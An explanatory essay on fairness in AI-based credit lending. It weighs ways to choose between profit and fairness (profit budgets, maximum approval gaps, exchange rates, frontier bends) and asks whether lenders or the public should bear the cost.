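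A fairness score can also leave out the harm to borrowers who default. In Hertweck and colleagues' bank example, a repaid loan is worth +10 to the borrower, a default −5, and refusing someone who would repay −1. But the fairness score counts only people who would repay, so the −5 never affects it. The fairest rule therefore lends to everyone who would repay, however many other borrowers it leaves in debt. The bank's profit doesn't include those borrowers' losses either, only the bank's own.

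### Choosing a point

One option is a profit budget, like the 1% or 2% limits on lost performance that some lenders set. With a 2% budget, the lender in the earlier list would choose scorecard B, the fairest within that limit. The rule is easy to explain to managers, but it doesn't account for how much fairness the lender gains for the profit it gives up. Gillis and colleagues simulated such limits and found that one would allow a model that narrowed the gap by just 0.75 points. On the German data, the same limits ruled out models that nearly eliminated the gap for a 4.5% loss of accuracy.

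Some lenders accept any model whose performance falls within the margin of error of the current one. A lender with less data will therefore accept a larger drop in performance, because its margin of error is wider. Other lenders accept a model that performs worse than the current one but better than the one the current model replaced.

The dispute between Upstart and its fair lending monitor shows how much can depend on the limit. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants and proposed a less discriminatory model. Upstart (2024) replied that this model would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and offered its own alternative. According to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024), the monitor called the issue "critical" and objected to requiring exactly equal performance. The monitor had the better argument on that point because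 performance estimates are so uncertain, but this doesn't settle how large a loss Upstart should have accepted.

Under a maximum gap, the lender instead chooses the most profitable model with a gap of, say, 10 points or less, which would be scorecard D. This gives applicants a clearer promise, but the limit is the same whatever it costs the lender to meet. A lender at 11 points might comply for almost nothing while another has to give up a third of its profit, and neither has a reason to go below 10 even if narrowing the gap by another point would cost very little. A lender can also meet the limit by refusing more people in the better-off group.

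An exchange rate deals with both problems by setting how many points the gap must shrink for each point of accuracy lost. Gillis and colleagues tested rates between one and four points. This fits the logic of marginal cost, since the lender keeps narrowing the gap until the next point would lose more accuracy than the rate allows. The rate is hard to agree on, and a fixed rate can also miss models where the frontier bends inward.

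Finally, a lender can look for the bend in the curve, where further reductions suddenly become expensive, though many frontiers, like the smooth curve in the two-group example, have no clear bend. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) automates a similar idea by choosing the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best value on each measure. The choice depends on how the lender scales profit and fairness. If the lender measures each as a share of its range on the frontier, D is the closest scorecard to the ideal. If it had never built E, the ranges would shrink and B would be the closest, even though the lender was never going to use E.

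The most defensible choice seems to be an exchange rate combined with a maximum gap to protect applicants from very unequal treatment. The exchange rate requires the lender to state how much it values fairness, while the other rules leave that judgment implicit in a percentage or a choice of scale.

### Who should bear the cost?

One reason to make lenders pay for fairness is that they choose the model, while applicants usually can't see how it works or avoid its effects. Paying also gives lenders a reason to look for a cheaper solution. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that lenders shouldn't have to make unprofitable decisions. A lender that gives up 5% of its profit, however, still keeps 95% of it.

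The main argument against making lenders pay to reduce the gap is that they often didn't cause the differences in income or credit history behind it. They may also pass the cost on to borrowers. Recovering 17 million euros on a 1 billion euro book would add about 17 euros to the cost of a 1,000 euro loan, including for borrowers in the disadvantaged group.

The burden would also fall unevenly across lenders. In the two-group example, equal approval rates cost 2.8% of profit when the disadvantaged group was a tenth of applicants and 15.6% when it was half. A lender could therefore lose a larger share of its profit by serving more disadvantaged people, which would give it a reason not to seek them as customers. Fang and colleagues also cite a 2022 model by Fu and colleagues in which requiring equal outcomes can weaken firms' incentive to invest in accurate models, and sometimes leaves everyone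 worse off, including the protected group.

Public subsidies could spread the cost more evenly. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulated five competing lenders and a regulator that learned by trial and error how to tax them. The learned policy did better than an unregulated market and simpler linear policies. But a real regulator would have far less information than the simulated one, and *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies* (2022) warns that rules which look sensible for each buyer separately can backfire across the market.

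The case for making lenders bear the cost of fairness is therefore strongest for the first reductions in unfairness, which are usually cheap, and for gaps caused by a lender's own poor model or data. It is weaker for near-perfect fairness when that requires many loans that lose money and may harm the borrowers. For those final reductions, public spending on subsidies or on better credit data for underserved groups would be easier to justify than a requirement on each lender.
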